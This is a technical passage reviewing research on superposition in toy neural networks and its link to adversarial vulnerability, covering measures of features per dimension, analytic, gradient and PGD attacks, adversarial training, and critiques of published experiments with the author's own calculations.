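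The larger models probably avoid dead classes because more of their samples have several active inputs. In the tied autoencoder, a feature's overlap with itself is ‖W_i‖², which is never negative, so a feature cannot die from an unlucky sign. Anyone who trains the small ReLU classifier should check its accuracy on each class before attacking it, because a dead class would look like a vulnerability.

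### Measuring superposition, and the scale objection

F counts features correctly only if each stored feature has a column of length about 1, and in many networks nothing keeps the columns at that length. For example, multiplying one weight matrix of a ReLU classifier without biases by 3 triples every logit, because ReLU(3v) = 3 ReLU(v) for any number v. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network makes the same decision on every input, but F for that matrix becomes nine times as large.

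*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) raises the same objection and adds that the measure requires knowing which features the weights represent, and this is unknown in real networks. It still uses F as a baseline in toy models because no other weight-based measure was available for comparison.

The objection does not apply to the tied autoencoder in the same way, because training determines the scale of W. The readouts are W^T W x, so multiplying W by 3 multiplies them by 9. A single active feature with the value 0.5 would then come out at 4.5 before the bias, and the squared error would be large.

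Part of any rise in F = ‖W‖_F²/m may come from longer columns of W rather than more stored features. For example, a pentagon stores five features in two dimensions, or 2.5 per dimension, but its F is 3.6 when its columns have a squared length of 1.45 to make up for a bias of −0.45. A simple check is to count the columns whose length is above, say, one half. Another is to compute the dimensionality D_i of each feature, which stays the same when W is rescaled because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

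Nothing fixes the scale of the weights in the argmax classifier. Doubling the encoder and halving the decoder leaves every logit unchanged, and scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss on any input the network already classifies correctly, so the weights tend to grow with training time. Stevinson and colleagues therefore use k/m as their measure. This ratio counts every class, whether or not the network can tell them apart, but their definition of superposition also requires that a decoder can approximately recover the features, and the 95% accuracy threshold checks this.

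The mean absolute cosine between pairs of class directions, also computed for the classification heads of image models, works equally well in the toy classifier. It is 0 for perpendicular directions and 0.56 for directions forming a regular pentagon, regardless of the vectors' lengths.

Attack gain has the same scale problem as F. Tripling the decoder triples how far a perturbation moves the margin, but it also triples the margin, so the smallest budget that changes the decision stays the same. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore use budgets or robust accuracy.

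### Why gradient attacks can fail on sparse inputs

Elhage and colleagues first attacked their autoencoders with gradient descent but had difficulty finding strong perturbations on extremely sparse inputs. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which the gradient does not point toward a strong perturbation even though one exists. In their sparsest models, the output ReLUs were in the zero regime 99% of the time.

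A gradient attack on the pentagon has no direction to follow from an empty input, even though the network is vulnerable there. With unit vectors and a bias of −0.25, all five readouts are −0.25 and all five outputs are zero. A tiny change to the input leaves the outputs at zero, so the gradient of the error is exactly zero. But a perturbation of length 0.3 along one row of the Gram matrix raises that feature's readout by 0.47, giving an output of 0.22.

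A gradient attack can also stall when the reconstruction is perfect, because the squared error is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero, even if all the ReLUs are active.

### The analytic attack

Elhage and colleagues avoided gradients altogether and used the closed-form perturbation for each readout. For a given network and input:

1. Compute the average length of the inputs and set the budget ε to one tenth of it.
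2. Compute the Gram matrix G = W^T W.
3. For each feature i, take row i of G and rescale it to length ε.
4. Add each of these n perturbations to the input in turn, and run the network on each result.
5. Keep the perturbation that does the most damage.

Step 3 can use either sign, and it is worth trying both, because fabricating a feature and suppressing one can require perturbations of very different sizes. This takes 2n runs per input, which is little compute for a toy network.

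### Noise and one gradient step

Gorton and Lewis mainly use a gradient attack, because the analytic attack is optimal for maximizing the largest error in any single output but may be weak at increasing the total squared error.

An example shows how the two can differ (own calculation). Suppose two features from different antipodal pairs are active and each readout is already 0.1 too low, for a total squared error of 0.020. With a budget of 0.1, the analytic attack lowers one readout by a further 0.141 and raises the total to 0.068. Splitting the budget equally lowers both readouts by 0.1 and raises the total to 0.080. The gradient of the squared error points toward the equal split because it weights each output by its existing error.

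Their procedure is short:

1. Set ε to one tenth of the average input length, as before.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to the input, to avoid gradient problems.
3. Compute the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the noisy input.
4. Rescale the gradient to length ε and add it to the input.
5. Run the network and record the error.

The noise moves the input off the point of perfect reconstruction, so the gradient is no longer zero. It does not reliably fix the masking caused by closed ReLUs, since small noise opens only readouts that were already close to zero. In the empty pentagon, no perturbation shorter than 0.16 opens any readout. Gorton and Lewis stop at a density of 0.1, where about ten of the 100 features are active on a typical input, so many ReLUs are probably open. On much sparser data the analytic attack is safer. Running both attacks and keeping the worse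 result takes little compute. Gorton and Lewis also repeated their main experiment with the analytic attack.

Noise added to the input should count toward the budget. If the code then takes a full step of length ε, the total change can slightly exceed ε, which matters most when ε is small.

### Projected gradient descent

Stevinson and colleagues attack their classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the budget:

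1. Choose the norm and the budget ε, and set the step size to ε/4.
2. Start from the clean input or from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input.
4. Under an L2 budget, move by ε/4 in the direction of the gradient. Under a max-norm budget, move every entry by ε/4 in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Under an L2 budget, shrink the total change to length ε if it is longer. Under a max-norm budget, limit the change to each entry to ε.
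6. Clip the entries to the range that the data allow.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there have been 50 steps.
8. Run the whole search five times and keep any success.

This version is untargeted. It raises the loss on the true class, and any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack computes the loss for a chosen class and steps in the opposite direction to reduce it.

One step would be enough if the classifier had only two classes. With more, the gradient of the loss for true class s is

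Σ p_c W_e^T (w_c − w_s), summed over all classes c

where p_c is the probability that the network gives class c. Each term contains the optimal perturbation toward one particular class, so the gradient is an average of those perturbations weighted by probability. At first it may point between several classes. As the input approaches one class's boundary, that class takes most of the remaining probability, and the later steps turn toward it.

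Five runs of PGD help only if they start from different points, because PGD has no other randomness and runs from the clean input would all give the same answer. Anyone using someone else's code should check that the starting point changes between runs, even if the paper reports several restarts. Stevinson and colleagues also tried two attacks that do not use the network's gradients, which guards against gradient masking.

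### Measuring damage in the autoencoder

Both Elhage and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis report the autoencoder's vulnerability divided by that of a network without superposition. For the denominator, Gorton and Lewis use the vulnerability of the model trained on data with a density of 1.

That model has an F of about 1, but its features are not necessarily perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues point out that when every feature is always active, nothing favours the individual features as directions, and the network represents arbitrary mixtures of them. With 100 equally important features, it keeps the part of the input that lies in some 20-dimensional subspace and fills in average values for the rest. The model is still a sensible reference because no perturbation of length ε can move its output by more than ε.

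The experimenter must also decide what to compare the attacked output with. Gorton and Lewis describe maximising the reconstruction error on the perturbed input, which could mean the output's distance from either the clean input or the perturbed one.

For the dense model, an attack can add ten times as much error when the reference is the perturbed input instead of the clean one (own calculation). The average input has a length of 5.8, so the budget is 0.58. Without an attack, the total squared error is about 6.7, all of it from the 80 dimensions that the network drops. With the clean input as the reference, an attack can add at most 0.33 to this error. With the perturbed input, it can add 3.3 by pushing the input further in the directions that the network drops. This makes the input harder to reproduce but exploits no interference.

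The clean input is therefore the better reference here, although even a perfect network that copies its input exactly would also copy the perturbation and have an error of ε². This error is the same for every input, so it can serve as the floor for comparisons. The clean error should be subtracted before dividing. Otherwise, because 6.7 is much larger than 0.33, the ratio mostly compares how many features each network drops.

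### Recomputing the true label

Stevinson and colleagues count an attack on the argmax classifier as successful only if it changes the prediction but not the true label, which they recompute from the perturbed block sums.

This example, constructed for this report, shows why the second condition matters. Each class has two inputs. Class A's inputs are 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, and class B's are 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3. All other inputs are zero. The network has as many dimensions as classes and computes every sum exactly, so it correctly predicts A. An attacker lowers both of A's inputs by 0.04 and raises both of B's by 0.04, a change of length 0.08.

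The sums are now 0.32 for A and 0.38 for B, so the network correctly predicts B. Comparing this prediction with the original label would wrongly count it as a successful attack, because the perturbation changed the correct label.

A perfect network would look fragile if the labels were not recomputed after the attack. Suppose each class has one input, each sample has one active input, and the L2 budget is 0.2, the value Stevinson and colleagues use for most of their toy results. An attacker can shift the difference between two classes by up to 0.28. The active value is uniform between 0 and 1, so about 28% of samples could change class. The perfect network would have a robust accuracy of about 72%, and an experimenter would wrongly attribute the errors to superposition, which the network doesn't have.

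Recomputing the label only at the end of the attack causes the opposite error. In the pentagon classifier, the perturbation from class 0 to class 1 is adversarial for budgets between 0.112 and about 0.40. With a budget of 0.5, an attack that uses all of it pushes the evidence past the tie, so the label changes along with the prediction and the attempt counts as a failure. Raising the budget can therefore lower the success rate. The code should check after every step whether the prediction has changed while the label has not, and record a success if this is true at any step.

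A perturbation that corrects the network's mistake on a clean input also meets the two conditions, because the prediction changes and the true label does not. Such a perturbation is not an attack. Testing only clean inputs that the network classifies correctly excludes these cases.

### A budget that depends on sparsity

A budget of 10% of the average input length changes with the density of the data. The table gives the values for 100 features (own calculation).

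| Density | Average input length | Budget ε | ε² | Inputs with no active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.33 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.032 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 37% |

In Gorton and Lewis's experiment, the perturbation budget ε is about three times smaller for the sparsest model than for the dense one. Squared error grows with the square of the perturbation, so if both networks amplified perturbations equally and had no other error, the sparse one would appear ten times less vulnerable. The measured growth of vulnerability with superposition is therefore an underestimate. Dividing the added error by ε² corrects for this when the clean error is close to zero.

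A fixed budget of 0.58 is modest for an input with 100 active features, but on very sparse data it exceeds the average value of an active feature, 0.5. The attacker could then erase the only feature present without using interference. Scaling the budget to the input keeps the attack small compared with the signal, but on very sparse data the budget can become too small to overcome the bias, and a network may look robust only because the attack is weak. Reporting results under both rules would show which of these effects is occurring.

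The average rule also gives every input the same budget, including the empty ones, which make up more than a third of inputs at a density of 0.01. For adversarial training, Gorton and Lewis define the budget as 10% of each input's own length, so an empty input gets no perturbation. Either rule is valid, but mixing them means the network trains against one attack and is tested against another.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that changing the density also changes the test data. They expect sparser inputs to hide vulnerability, because fewer ReLUs are active for an attack to exploit. As a partial check, they compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks trained at the same density. The adversarially trained networks have less superposition, so this comparison varies superposition while leaving the clean data unchanged.

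## How attack strength grows with features per dimension and sparsity

When a toy network's features form a tight frame of unit-length vectors, the predicted growth in attack strength with features per dimension (F) depends on what the experimenter measures.

### Predictions for a tight frame

Under an L2 budget ε, the strongest attack on a single readout moves it by ε√F, so the squared error in that readout grows in proportion to F. The total squared error over all n readouts grows as F². The hidden state moves by at most ε√F because W W^T is F times the identity, and mapping the hidden state back to n readouts multiplies the movement by another √F, for a total distance of Fε.

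| F | Example | Movement of one readout (× ε) | Squared error in one readout (× ε²) | Total squared error, ignoring the ReLU (× ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perpendicular features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Antipodal pairs | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.5 | Pentagon | 1.58 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 100 features in 20 dimensions | 2.24 | 5 | 25 |

The last column overstates the effect of an attack on a real autoencoder, because the ReLU removes part of the spillover onto other readouts. In an antipodal pair, the two readouts are equal and opposite, so at most one is above zero. An attack that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the ReLU removes the drop. Without biases, an attack on a network of antipodal pairs can therefore change the output by at most 2ε² in total squared error for any input, instead of 4ε².

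The reduction is similar in the pentagon (own calculation). On an empty input, an attack on one readout changes the output by 2.98ε², and no perturbation changes it by more than 3.27ε². When every readout counts, the figure is 6.25ε². Both examples fall much closer to F than to F².

A negative bias reduces the damage further. With a bias of −0.25, a silent feature produces no output until the attacker raises its readout by 0.25, which takes a budget of 0.11 in a network with F = 5. Smaller attacks have no effect on silent features, so damage plotted against F can stay flat at first and then rise steeply.

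### Sweeps with the autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues ran the first sweep, applying the analytic attack to autoencoders trained on progressively sparser data. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and its curve closely paralleled that of F.

Let F be the number of features per dimension. Damage would triple by F = 1.73 if it grew as F², before all the features had formed antipodal pairs, but not until F = 3 if it grew linearly. The parallel curves fit linear growth better. An attack on a single readout should produce linear growth if inactive ReLUs suppress most of its effect on the other outputs.

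Gorton and Lewis repeated the analytic attack on their 30 models. Superposition began at a density of about 0.6, and the networks moved beyond antipodal pairs at about 0.25. F and vulnerability correlated at about 0.99 across the models.

A correlation that high indicates that vulnerability rises steadily with F, but it can't determine which power of F the rise follows. If F ran evenly from 1 to 3, F and F² would have a correlation of 0.99 (own calculation). Plotting log damage against log F would distinguish linear growth (slope 1) from quadratic growth (slope 2).

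The attack budget shrinks as density falls, which complicates both sweeps. For 100 features, ε² falls about tenfold between densities of 1 and 0.1. If a sparse network reconstructed its clean inputs perfectly, an attack could add at most F²ε² to its error. F would then have to exceed 3.2 before the sparsest network lost more than the densest one in absolute terms. Both groups saw vulnerability rise at much lower F.

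One likely reason is that sparse networks with many active features make errors even on clean inputs, and an attacker can push in the direction of an existing error. If the clean output is off by a distance e, moving it another d in the same direction adds 2ed + d² to the squared error. With F = 2.5 and the budget of 0.18 that goes with a density of 0.1, d can reach 0.45, ignoring the ReLU. If e = 1, the attack then adds up to 1.1. For the dense network it adds at most 0.33, although the budget is three times larger.

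Most of that 1.1 comes from the term 2ed, which grows as F rather than F². Linear growth in a published curve could therefore come from the ReLU, from existing errors or from both. Reporting the clean error, the budget and the added error separately for each network would let readers distinguish these causes.

Under the gradient attack, which Gorton and Lewis use for their main results, vulnerability again rose with sparsity and with F, except for one striking dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. This dip is the clearest evidence in the sweeps that F alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

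### Robust accuracy at fixed width

Stevinson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2 changed as they added classes to classifiers with the hidden dimension fixed at 2 or 5.

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | Number of classes, m = 2 | Robust accuracy, m = 2 | Number of classes, m = 5 | Robust accuracy, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 5 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 75.8% | 10 | 87.2% |
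| 3 | 6 | 31.0% | 15 | 59.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 11.1% | 20 | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily and steeply at both widths as k/m, the number of classes per dimension, increases. Raising k/m from two to three lowers the narrower network's robust accuracy by 45 percentage points.

The formula for the smallest budget that flips a decision predicts a fall of about this size. Suppose the two-dimensional network spaces its classes evenly around a circle and each class has one input. Suppose also that each sample has one active input, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An L2 budget of 0.2 then flips every sample whose active value is below some threshold. The estimates below are this reference's own.

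| Classes in two dimensions | Measured | Estimate, inputs may go below zero | Estimate, inputs must stay at zero or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.8% | 60% | 65% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 31% | 47% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 0% | 23% |

For six and eight classes, the measured values lie within or at the edge of the range between the two estimates, and for four classes the result is better than either estimate. The agreement is rough because real samples often have several active inputs and the trained directions may not be evenly spaced. But the estimates contain no fitted constants, so interference alone can produce a collapse of this size.

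Stevinson and colleagues also compare the two widths and conclude that more width at the same k/m improves robustness. This holds for the last three rows, where the wider network gains 11, 28 and 22 points, but in the first row it does 6.7 points worse.

The accuracy lost in the first row probably comes from mistakes on clean inputs rather than from attacks, since the same researchers found no successful attacks when there were as many dimensions as classes. Wider networks with more classes see more inputs with several active classes, and a network that has not learned perfectly balanced weights will get some of these wrong. At a density of 0.1, 20% of non-empty five-class samples have two or more active classes, compared with 5% of two-class samples (own calculation). Clean accuracy for each cell of the table would show whether this explanation is right.

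In the other rows, geometry explains part of the gain from width. Six directions in a plane must include neighbours with an overlap of at least 0.5, but 16 directions in five dimensions can be arranged so that every overlap is 0.2 or below. By the budget formula, flipping a decision between the closest classes takes about 22% more budget in that arrangement than in the hexagon, even though k/m is slightly higher (3.2 instead of 3). Under the same assumptions as before, and with inputs allowed to go below zero, estimated robust accuracy rises from 31% to 43%. Measured robust accuracy rises from 31% to 59%.

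Geometry does not explain the gain at k/m = 2. If both networks use antipodal pairs, the closest classes that can be confused have an overlap of 0 at either width, so the estimate is 60% to 65% for both, but the measured values are 75.8% and 87.2%. Measured robust accuracy can only overstate a network's true robustness, because any input on which the search fails counts as safe. An experimenter should repeat the attack with more restarts and compare it with the closed-form perturbation toward every class before attributing the 87.2% to width.

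Adding classes at the same sparsity also changes the test data, because each sample has more active inputs and the gap between the top two classes shrinks. If A classes are active, with one input each, this gap averages 1/(A + 1), so it drops from 0.5 with one active class to 0.25 with three. Some of the fall at each width is therefore due to smaller gaps in the data rather than more interference.

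### The two effects of sparsity

In the autoencoder sweeps, greater sparsity changes the geometry the network learns. It also gives the attacker starting inputs that have smaller norms and activate fewer ReLUs.

Gorton and Lewis expect sparser inputs to hide vulnerability, which is reasonable for attacks on silent features. But their expectation leaves out attacks that add to existing errors, and clean error also changes with density.

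Testing every network on the same inputs would separate the two effects. An experimenter could train at 30 densities as before, but attack every network with the same budget on samples that have, for example, exactly three active features. Any remaining differences would come from the weights. Networks trained on dense data may reconstruct such samples poorly, so the experimenter should report the clean error here too.

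Shorter inputs also produce less interference. We judge an attack's strength relative to the interference the network already handles, and when the attack budget is a fraction r of the input length, this relative strength barely depends on sparsity. The following estimate is original to this reference.

Let q be the average squared value of a feature, including the samples where it is zero. The features other than i contribute Σ G_ij x_j to readout i. If the features are independent and the overlaps have mixed signs, so that the average contributions cancel, the typical size of this sum is

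typical interference = √(F − 1) × √q

because the squared overlaps in a row of G add up to F − 1. The input has a typical length of √(nq), so the budget is ε = r√(nq), and the strongest attack through interference alone moves the readout by

worst-case interference = √(F − 1) × r√(nq)

Dividing one by the other gives

worst-case / typical = r√n

F and the sparsity cancel. Coordinating the signs of all the changes multiplies their effect by about √n, and the small budget reduces it by a factor of r.

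With the 100 features and 10% budget used by Gorton and Lewis, the ratio is 1, meaning the worst perturbation adds about as much interference as an ordinary input produces. The ratio rises to 2 with 400 features and to 10 with 10,000. A toy sweep with 100 features therefore tests a fairly mild attack, and its results may understate how vulnerable larger networks are under the same budget rule.

The estimate assumes a tight frame of unit-length features, an L2 budget and an attacker who does not change the target feature's own input. It is least accurate at the two ends of the density range. At a density of 1, every feature is always on, so the bias can absorb the constant part of the interference. The remaining fluctuations are half as large as the full interference, and the ratio rises to as much as 2r√n. At a density of 0.01 with 100 features, many inputs are empty and the average input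 length is only 70% of the root-mean-square length √(nq), so the ratio falls to about 0.7r√n. The estimate also assumes that features are active independently, which fails when they tend to be active together.

Even when the ratio is constant, the attack may do different amounts of harm at different sparsities. On sparse data, ordinary interference is absent from most inputs and large on a few, and the bias is tuned to that pattern. The attacker can add interference to any input, including those that would otherwise have none.

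### The antipodal dip

Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they suggest that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others. The effect of the ReLU in antipodal pairs may explain the dip, though this is my own reasoning and no published experiment has tested it.

In a tight frame without biases, a small perturbation can change the output by at most

F × λ × ε²

in total squared error. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the sum of W_i W_i^T over the features whose ReLUs are open. It measures how crowded the open features are in their most crowded direction. If all the ReLUs are open, λ equals F and the total is F²ε². If the open features are perpendicular to each other, λ is 1 and the total is only Fε².

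Antipodal pairs always give the lower value, because each pair has only one open feature and different pairs are perpendicular. Other arrangements with the same F can give a higher one. Four unit vectors in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees form a tight frame with an F of 2, as do two antipodal pairs at right angles. When the two middle features are equally active, all four readouts are positive, so λ is 2 and an attacker can change the output by 4ε², twice the limit for the pairs. A trained autoencoder would avoid this arrangement because its positive overlaps increase the loss, but it shows that networks with the same F can differ by a factor of two in this limit.

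This would produce a dip in the sweep. Before all the features form antipodal pairs, the data are dense and many ReLUs are open, so a network with F = 1.7 could allow a change of up to 2.9ε². Once all the features have formed pairs, the limit drops to 2ε², although F has risen to 2. In more crowded arrangements, open features overlap again and the limit rises, for example to 3.27ε² for the pentagon on an empty input.

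One could test this explanation on the trained networks by recording which ReLUs are open on each test input, computing λ, and plotting the damage against Fλ instead of F. The dip should disappear if the explanation is right. If it remains, the biases or the clean errors are more likely causes.

### Adversarial training in toy models

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training a network to resist attacks should reduce its superposition. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this by attacking a randomly chosen feature with the analytic perturbation at each training step. Superposition fell, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as long as the input, which they considered unreasonably large.

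A short calculation suggests why the attacks had to be so large (own estimate). A network with n/2 dimensions can store n features in antipodal pairs. Its clean error is small if features are rarely active together, but an attack adds up to 2ε². If the network instead drops half the features and gives each of the others its own dimension, an attack adds only ε², but the dropped features add about nq/2 to its error. The two networks do equally well on attacked inputs when ε² = nq/2. Since ε² = r²nq, this happens at r = 0.71, whatever the sparsity or the number of features.

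If training gives equal weight to clean inputs, the break-even point rises to r = 1. The reported 80% lies between the two values. The calculation is crude because it compares only two extreme networks and assumes the worst attack rather than one on a random feature. Still, it shows that a network gains a lot from superposition on sparse data, since at a budget of 10% the extra damage from antipodal pairs is one-fiftieth of the loss from dropping half the features.

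An attack budget of 10% can still affect features that are barely worth representing. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension (F) and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. Graphs of the overlaps between features looked very similar in the two groups.

Many of these networks were also more robust than expected from their F. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compare in detail, the average off-diagonal interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Adversarial training could have caused this difference by rearranging the features so that they interfere less, or simply by dropping features. If a network with 100 features dropped 30 and left the rest unchanged, the average over all off-diagonal entries would fall by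 51%, because every entry involving a dropped feature becomes zero (own calculation). To detect a rearrangement, the experimenter should average only over the features that the network keeps.

At the same F, a network with shorter columns would be more robust. Suppose a unit-length tight frame has an F of 2.5, and training shrinks every column to a squared length of 0.8. F falls by 20% to 2.0, but the squared gain falls by 36% to 1.6, since it depends on the fourth power of the length. A network with unit-length columns and an F of 2.0 has a squared gain of 2.0. Comparing column lengths in ordinary and robust networks would show whether this shrinking happens in practice.

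### Which features the network drops

At all four sparsity levels that Elimadi tested, from 0.78 to 0.90, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. A feature counted as dropped if its column norm was below 0.01. Elimadi chose this range because the two kinds of network differ there, whereas both drop most features at a sparsity of 0.7 or below and keep them all at 0.98 or above.

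To find out which features the networks drop, Elimadi then built data with two groups of features, multiplying the values of 30 by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. Ordinary networks dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

Elimadi interprets the weak features as non-robust, meaning useful on clean data but easy for an attacker to disrupt, and argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding them. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial training discards low-amplitude features first, but it is weaker evidence that interference is the reason. The attack budget is one tenth of the average input length, which the strong features dominate, so it is about 1.0 at a sparsity of 0.88 (own calculation). A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase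 or invent one by changing its input directly, even in a network with a dimension for every feature. Repeating the experiment with one dimension per feature would show how much of the effect depends on superposition.

The evidence on geometry is also consistent with arrangements other than antipodal pairs. Elimadi interprets a value near −1 as a preference for antipodal pairs, but this value is the sum of a feature's signed overlaps with all the others. The sum is −1 in any arrangement of unit vectors that add up to zero, including a pentagon as well as an antipodal pair. The full list of overlaps would distinguish these two, as would the dimensionality of each feature, which is 1/2 in a pair and 2/5 in a pentagon.

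### When robustness comes with more features

Outside these toy autoencoders, adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates that number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The estimate is the number of equally active features that would have the same entropy as the measured activation, where entropy reflects how evenly the activation is spread over those directions.

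By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while improving robustness. Networks with capacity to spare on simple tasks gained features, while networks short of capacity for their task lost them. The paper presents this as contradicting the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

The contradiction is weaker if vulnerability depends on which features overlap and how strongly the network responds to them, as the toy results suggest. A network could then add features and still become more robust, for example by storing the new ones at right angles to the directions that matter for its decisions. The feature count is also uncertain. Shi and colleagues point out that it depends on the sparse autoencoder that produced it, so a change in the count may partly reflect how well the autoencoder fits each network.

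## Testing whether attacks follow the interference pattern

Robust accuracy falls steeply as a classifier stores more classes per dimension, but the fall alone does not show how the attacks work. If they exploit interference, the change an attack makes to each input should match the overlaps between class directions, computed from the weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on the argmax classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, an earlier version of their conference paper.

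### The cosine test

PGD follows the gradient of the loss and does not use the formula in Proposition 1. The test checks whether it arrives at the same perturbation anyway:

1. Train five classifiers with different random seeds at each size.
2. Run 1,000 PGD attacks on each classifier and keep the perturbations that succeed.
3. For each one, take the source class s and the class t that the network predicts after the attack, and compute the Proposition 1 direction, W_e^T (w_t − w_s).
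4. Compute the cosine similarity between the perturbation and this direction. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
5. Average the cosines within each seed, and do the same for random perturbations of equal length.

| Classes and dimensions | PGD, linear network | PGD, ReLU version | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.00 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
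| 90 in 30 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Let a be the Proposition 1 direction. In a linear network, a perturbation of length ε moves the margin between t and s by ε‖a‖ times its cosine with a. A cosine of 0.92 therefore means that PGD moved the margin 92% as far as the best possible perturbation of the same length.

The published spreads, between 0.00 and 0.02, describe averages rather than single attacks. The cosine of a random direction over six inputs typically strays from zero by about 0.41, while the average of 1,000 such cosines would stay within 0.01 or 0.02 of zero (own calculation). Some PGD attacks could therefore match the formula poorly even though the spread for PGD is 0.00. Stevinson and colleagues also leave out perturbations shorter than the full budget, and the share they discard could affect the average.

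They ran two other attacks to check that the result does not depend on following gradients. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at random nearby points, and Square Attack changes random blocks of the input and keeps the changes that raise the loss. At a budget of 0.1, SPSA reached a cosine of 0.86 with 30 classes and 0.79 with 90, and Square Attack reached 0.55 with 90. PGD reached 0.95 and 0.97 at the same budget.

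SPSA probably does worse in the larger network because its gradient estimate gets noisier as the number of inputs grows. PGD's cosine with 90 classes is 0.97 here but 0.92 in the main test, so differences of a few hundredths between network sizes may come from the attack settings rather than the networks.

### What a high cosine proves

In any linear network, the Proposition 1 direction is the gradient of the margin. PGD follows the gradient, so a high cosine mainly shows that PGD works. The cosine would also be close to 1 in a network with as many dimensions as classes, where the directions are perpendicular. PGD would then lower the source input and raise the target input, which is exactly the perturbation the formula gives.

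Shi and colleagues warn that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition is involved, and the same therefore applies to the cosine. The paper's significance test does not address this problem, because its null hypothesis is that perturbations are random with respect to the geometry, and nobody expects that of a gradient attack on a linear network.

Stevinson and colleagues would probably reply that interference shows up in the gradient. They argue that the optimal perturbations exploit interference and that PGD finds nearly optimal perturbations, so PGD exploits interference too. This argument is sound once we know that the weights overlap. But the overlaps then already determine the direction of the best attack, so running PGD only checks that the search found it.

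They report a second kind of alignment that has the same weakness. For each class, they compare the change in its inputs with the dot product between the class's direction and the shift in the hidden state, and find a strong correlation. In a tight frame, this correlation is perfect whatever the frame's geometry if the perturbation is proportional to W_e^T (w_t − w_s) (own derivation). The hidden state then moves along W_e W_e^T (w_t − w_s), which is F times w_t − w_s, so each class's dot product with the hidden shift is proportional to the change in its inputs.

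### Better baselines than random noise

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because success itself forces the cosine above zero. To flip a decision from s to t, a perturbation δ must move the margin by at least z_s − z_t. Dividing by ‖a‖ and ‖δ‖ gives

cosine ≥ (smallest sufficient budget) / ‖δ‖

For an input that takes half of the budget to flip, every successful attack must have a cosine of at least 0.5, however it was found. If the smallest sufficient budgets are spread evenly between zero and the full budget, as they are when one input is active with a uniformly distributed value, the average minimum is also 0.5. Square Attack's 0.55 is close to that. (An attack that succeeds only on the easiest inputs would have a lower minimum.)

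The table gives the cosines that other perturbations would have with the Proposition 1 direction. All the values were calculated for this report, assuming 90 classes in 30 dimensions, a tight frame of unit vectors, and nearly perpendicular source and target directions.

| Perturbation | Cosine with the Proposition 1 direction |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0 |
| Best L2 perturbation toward a different wrong class | 0.50 |
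| Lower the source input and raise the target input, nothing else | 0.58 |
| Best max-norm perturbation toward the right target | 0.73 |
| Best L2 perturbation with no input below zero, only the source active | 0.82 |

PGD's 0.92 is higher than all of these, so the measured attacks did point toward the class they reached. The gap is smaller in two dimensions. With six classes in a regular hexagon, the best perturbations toward the source's neighbour and toward a class two steps from the source have a cosine of 0.87, so a score of 0.97 is not far above what an attack on the wrong target would get.

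The last row of the table also suggests that the toy attacks could push silent inputs below zero. Otherwise, more than half of the inputs would have to be active for the cap to rise from 0.82 to 0.92, but the networks reach high accuracy only on very sparse data. Stevinson and colleagues report 98% accuracy for 80 classes in 30 dimensions when 2% of inputs are active, and 63% when 11% are.

### What the attacks must use to succeed

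In an example with seven classes in two dimensions, an attack made the network classify a class 2 input as class 6 by raising some unrelated classes and lowering others, in line with their directions. The paper contrasts its account with two simpler ideas, that an attacker only increases the evidence for the target class and that the perturbation has no understandable relation to what the network represents.

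The cosine test can rule out the first of these ideas. A perturbation limited to the source and target inputs has a cosine of at most √((1 − overlap)/F) with the Proposition 1 direction. All three networks have three classes per dimension (F = 3), so with no overlap between source and target, this bound is 0.58, the value in the table. The measured attacks had far higher cosines, so they must have changed other inputs.

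The rule that a successful attack must leave the true label unchanged gives even stronger evidence that attacks use interference. Suppose that only the source and the target are active, that their directions have equal length, and that the encoder and decoder share these directions. The margin is then proportional to the gap in evidence between the two classes. If the attacker changes only these two inputs, the margin reaches zero exactly when the evidence is tied, so the network predicts the target only when the target has become the true label. To make the network predict the target while the label is still the source, the attacker has to change the inputs of other classes, which can affect the margin only through interference (own derivation).

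When other classes are active in the clean input, they already cause interference, so the attacker may need to add less. But in the sparse case, a single genuine success is better evidence of interference than a cosine of 0.97.

### As many dimensions as classes

By this reasoning, the attacks should disappear when the class directions no longer overlap, and they did disappear when Stevinson and colleagues set m = k. Zero successes in 1,000 independent attempts put the true success rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence (own calculation).

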